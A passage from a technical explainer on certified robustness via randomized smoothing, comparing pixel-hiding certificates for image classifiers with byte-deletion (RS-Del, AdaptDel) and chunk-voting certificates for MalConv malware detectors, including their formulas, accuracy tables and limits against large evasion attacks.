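There are far too many possible copies to label them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from a sample. They use 1,000 copies to find the leading label and another 10,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share of the vote, with 95% confidence. Each image's certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which they can reduce by using more copies.

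The choice of k, the number of visible pixels, is a trade-off between accuracy and the size of the certificate. With k = 5, the classifier got 32% of MNIST digits right. With k = 100, it got 98.75% right, but the median certificate was only 4 pixels, because a changed pixel is visible more often. The best compromise was k = 45, with 96.72% accuracy and a median certificate of 8 pixels, about 1% of the image.

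Levine and Feizi also attacked this classifier with a method that needs no gradients. On 275 digits, the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels. The smallest change that works on a typical digit is therefore between 9 and 31 pixels. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound, but this certification method can't raise the lower bound much, because at k = 45 even a unanimous vote certifies only 11 pixels.

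They argue that the certificate is tight because 8 pixels is close to the 9 that the same attack needs on an ordinary network. But the ordinary network is a different classifier, so this comparison is not evidence about the gap between 8 and 31, though it does show that the guarantee is large enough to be useful.

The defence reduces accuracy more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 7 pixels with 78.25% accuracy, compared with 93.02% for the same type of network without the defence. On ImageNet, the median certificate was 16 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.03%, and accuracy fell from about 76% to 61%. Another method, by Lee and colleagues, replaced pixels with random values instead of hiding them, so the input didn't show which pixels were genuine. Its median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet.

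The formula applies to any list of fixed length, including the 0s and 1s that describe an Android app. However, showing a detector 45 of every 784 features would reveal only three or four of the 62 features of an average DREBIN app. An 88% majority would probably be hard to reach with so few features.

### Deleting most of the bytes

Hiding positions doesn't work well for files read as bytes, because one inserted byte moves everything after it. To certify against edit distance, RS-Del (Huang and colleagues) instead deletes each byte with probability p, has a network label what is left, and takes a majority vote over 1,000 such copies. Another 4,000 copies give a lower limit on the winning label's share of the votes.

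It may seem odd that random deletions can protect against insertions and substitutions. The reason is that a file and its edited version still share a long sequence of bytes in the same order. Whenever the random deletions remove everything outside this shared sequence, the two files leave the same possible remnants. If an attacker substitutes r bytes, the chance that all of them are deleted is pʳ, so the argument is the same as for hidden pixels. The label is safe if

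μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5,

where μ is the winning label's share of the vote. Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the formula covers any mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. With p = 0.995 and r = 128, pʳ is about 0.53 and the label needs at least 97.4% of the vote. Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 138 edits.

They tested RS-Del on a collection of Windows programs, using MalConv as the network:

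| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified edits | Median share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | No certificate | – |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 0.0093% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.0555% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.2269% |

With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the detector's certified accuracy at 128 edits was 91%, meaning it labelled 91% of files correctly and could certify those labels against at least 128 edits. The median guarantee of 137 edits corresponds to a file of about 250,000 bytes, so it covers changes to roughly one byte in 1,800.

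The network does surprisingly well given that each copy contains only about 1,250 bytes of such a file. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signs of malware, such as how often each byte occurs, survive heavy deletion, and that others are repeated throughout the file. When they deleted whole machine instructions instead of individual bytes, the median certificate was 137 instructions, which covers more bytes than the median certificate for byte deletion.

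A defender can also strengthen the guarantee for malware by weakening it for harmless files, since attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look malicious. Huang and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least 5% of its copies were labelled malicious, and readjusted the network to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median certificate rose from 137 to 578 edits for malware and fell to 10 for harmless files. The share of missed malware hardly changed.

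### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

RS-Del deletes the same share of every file, whatever its length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of longer inputs, which can usually lose more and still be recognisable. This makes the proof harder, because an insertion or deletion changes the input's length and therefore the deletion rate.

They tested the idea on four collections of text, including reviews and spam. Compared with earlier methods, the average certificate grew by more than 50%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Just a handful of extra edits could account for that increase, because each edit can multiply the number of possible texts by a million or so.

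AdaptDel has not been tested on malware, but the formula for substitutions can be used to estimate how it might perform. If the defender kept about 1,250 bytes of a 1,000,000-byte file, a unanimous vote would certify about 554 substitutions instead of 138, which is still only 0.055% of the file. The number of certified substitutions would be larger for longer files, but their share of the file would not.

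Rocamora and colleagues certify edit distance for convolutional networks, the family MalConv belongs to, by limiting how sharply the network's output can change. This method needs no random copies, but according to Huang and colleagues it has much lower accuracy and much smaller guarantees than random deletion. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adapts random smoothing to the structured features of malware and targets malware that rewrites its own code.

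### A few guaranteed bytes against thousands of added ones

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. Byte-level malware detectors are an example. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that a file can still be malware after 1,000 bytes are modified, so an attacker has no reason to change only 137.

Huang and colleagues measured the median edit distance of five published attacks. The two that edit only file headers had medians of 17 and 58 edits, within the guarantee of 128. The other three had medians of about 17,000, 35,000 and 2.1 million. The guarantee therefore covers only the two header attacks, which fooled even the undefended detector at most 1% of the time in tests.

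The certificate is still useful because it also covers small edits that nobody has thought of yet. Huang and colleagues ran a set of detection rules written for YARA, a widely used scanning tool, and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could probably evade most of those rules with edits well within the guarantee.

Limiting the attacker to insertions doesn't extend the guarantee much either. A copy looks untouched only if all r added bytes are deleted, which still has probability pʳ. A unanimous vote therefore certifies at most 138 added bytes, far fewer than an attacker can easily add.

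RS-Del may or may not help against attacks that make more edits than it certifies. The attack with 2.1 million edits adds content from harmless programs. RS-Del reduced this attack's success rate from 99.2% to 54.1% on one collection, but on another the rate rose from 76.2% to 100%. Huang and colleagues call certification against attacks of this size an open challenge.

### Letting each part of the file vote

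One approach is to certify against large changes confined to one place. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that splits a file into chunks of, for example, 512 bytes. A network labels each chunk separately, and the file gets the majority label, or is labeled malicious if there is a tie. There are few enough chunks to label them all, so the certificate needs no sampling and has no chance of statistical error.

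An attacker who overwrites p consecutive bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p / 512⌉ + 1

chunks, where the brackets mean "round up". Each touched chunk can switch from malicious to harmless, which reduces the malicious lead by two votes. The label is safe if the lead is at least 2Δ. Added bytes create new chunks but leave the old votes alone, so a lead of Δ is enough. To keep the old chunks intact, Gibert and colleagues first pad each section of the program to a whole number of chunks.

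A file of 250,000 bytes has 489 chunks. If 440 vote malicious and 49 vote harmless, the lead of 391 votes certifies the label against any single overwritten stretch of up to 99,328 bytes, or against 199,680 added bytes. For the same file, RS-Del with its balanced threshold could guarantee the label against at most 138 edits.

On Windows programs of up to 1 MB, the version with MalConv and 512-byte chunks had these certified accuracies:

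| Size of the change, as a share of the original file | One stretch overwritten | Content added |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.06% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These guarantees are far larger than RS-Del's, but they cover a narrower kind of change. In the example with 489 chunks, the classifier tolerates 99,328 changed bytes in a row, but an attacker who changed one byte in each of 196 malicious chunks might flip enough votes to change the label. Huang and colleagues had already objected to an earlier chunk-based method because many published attacks don't keep to one stretch. The padding also protects only the sections that the attacker leaves alone. A byte inserted in the middle of a section could shift the rest of that section across chunk boundaries, and the formula doesn't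 seem to allow for this.

Gibert and colleagues also attacked both defences. After an attack with 10,000 bytes, their detector still caught 95.8% of malware and RS-Del caught 73.8%, both with MalConv. The comparison may be unfair to RS-Del, because Gibert and colleagues state that they deleted 3% of bytes "as in their original papers", but Huang and colleagues had deleted 97% in their own attack tests. If the 3% is not a misprint, the version of RS-Del that Gibert and colleagues tested could not have certified even one edit.

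However good the network is, a majority vote among chunks cannot guarantee a correct result if an attacker adds as much content as the file already contained, because the new chunks can cancel out every old one. The attack with a median of 2.1 million edits is larger than any file in Gibert and colleagues' collection, so this guarantee does not cover it either.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* selects features by hand that are hard to change without the malware's source code, rather than trying to certify a larger number of changes. An attacker who rents malware may not have that code. The guarantee depends on what the attacker can change, so adding more harmless bytes doesn't void it, but an attacker with the source code may get around it.
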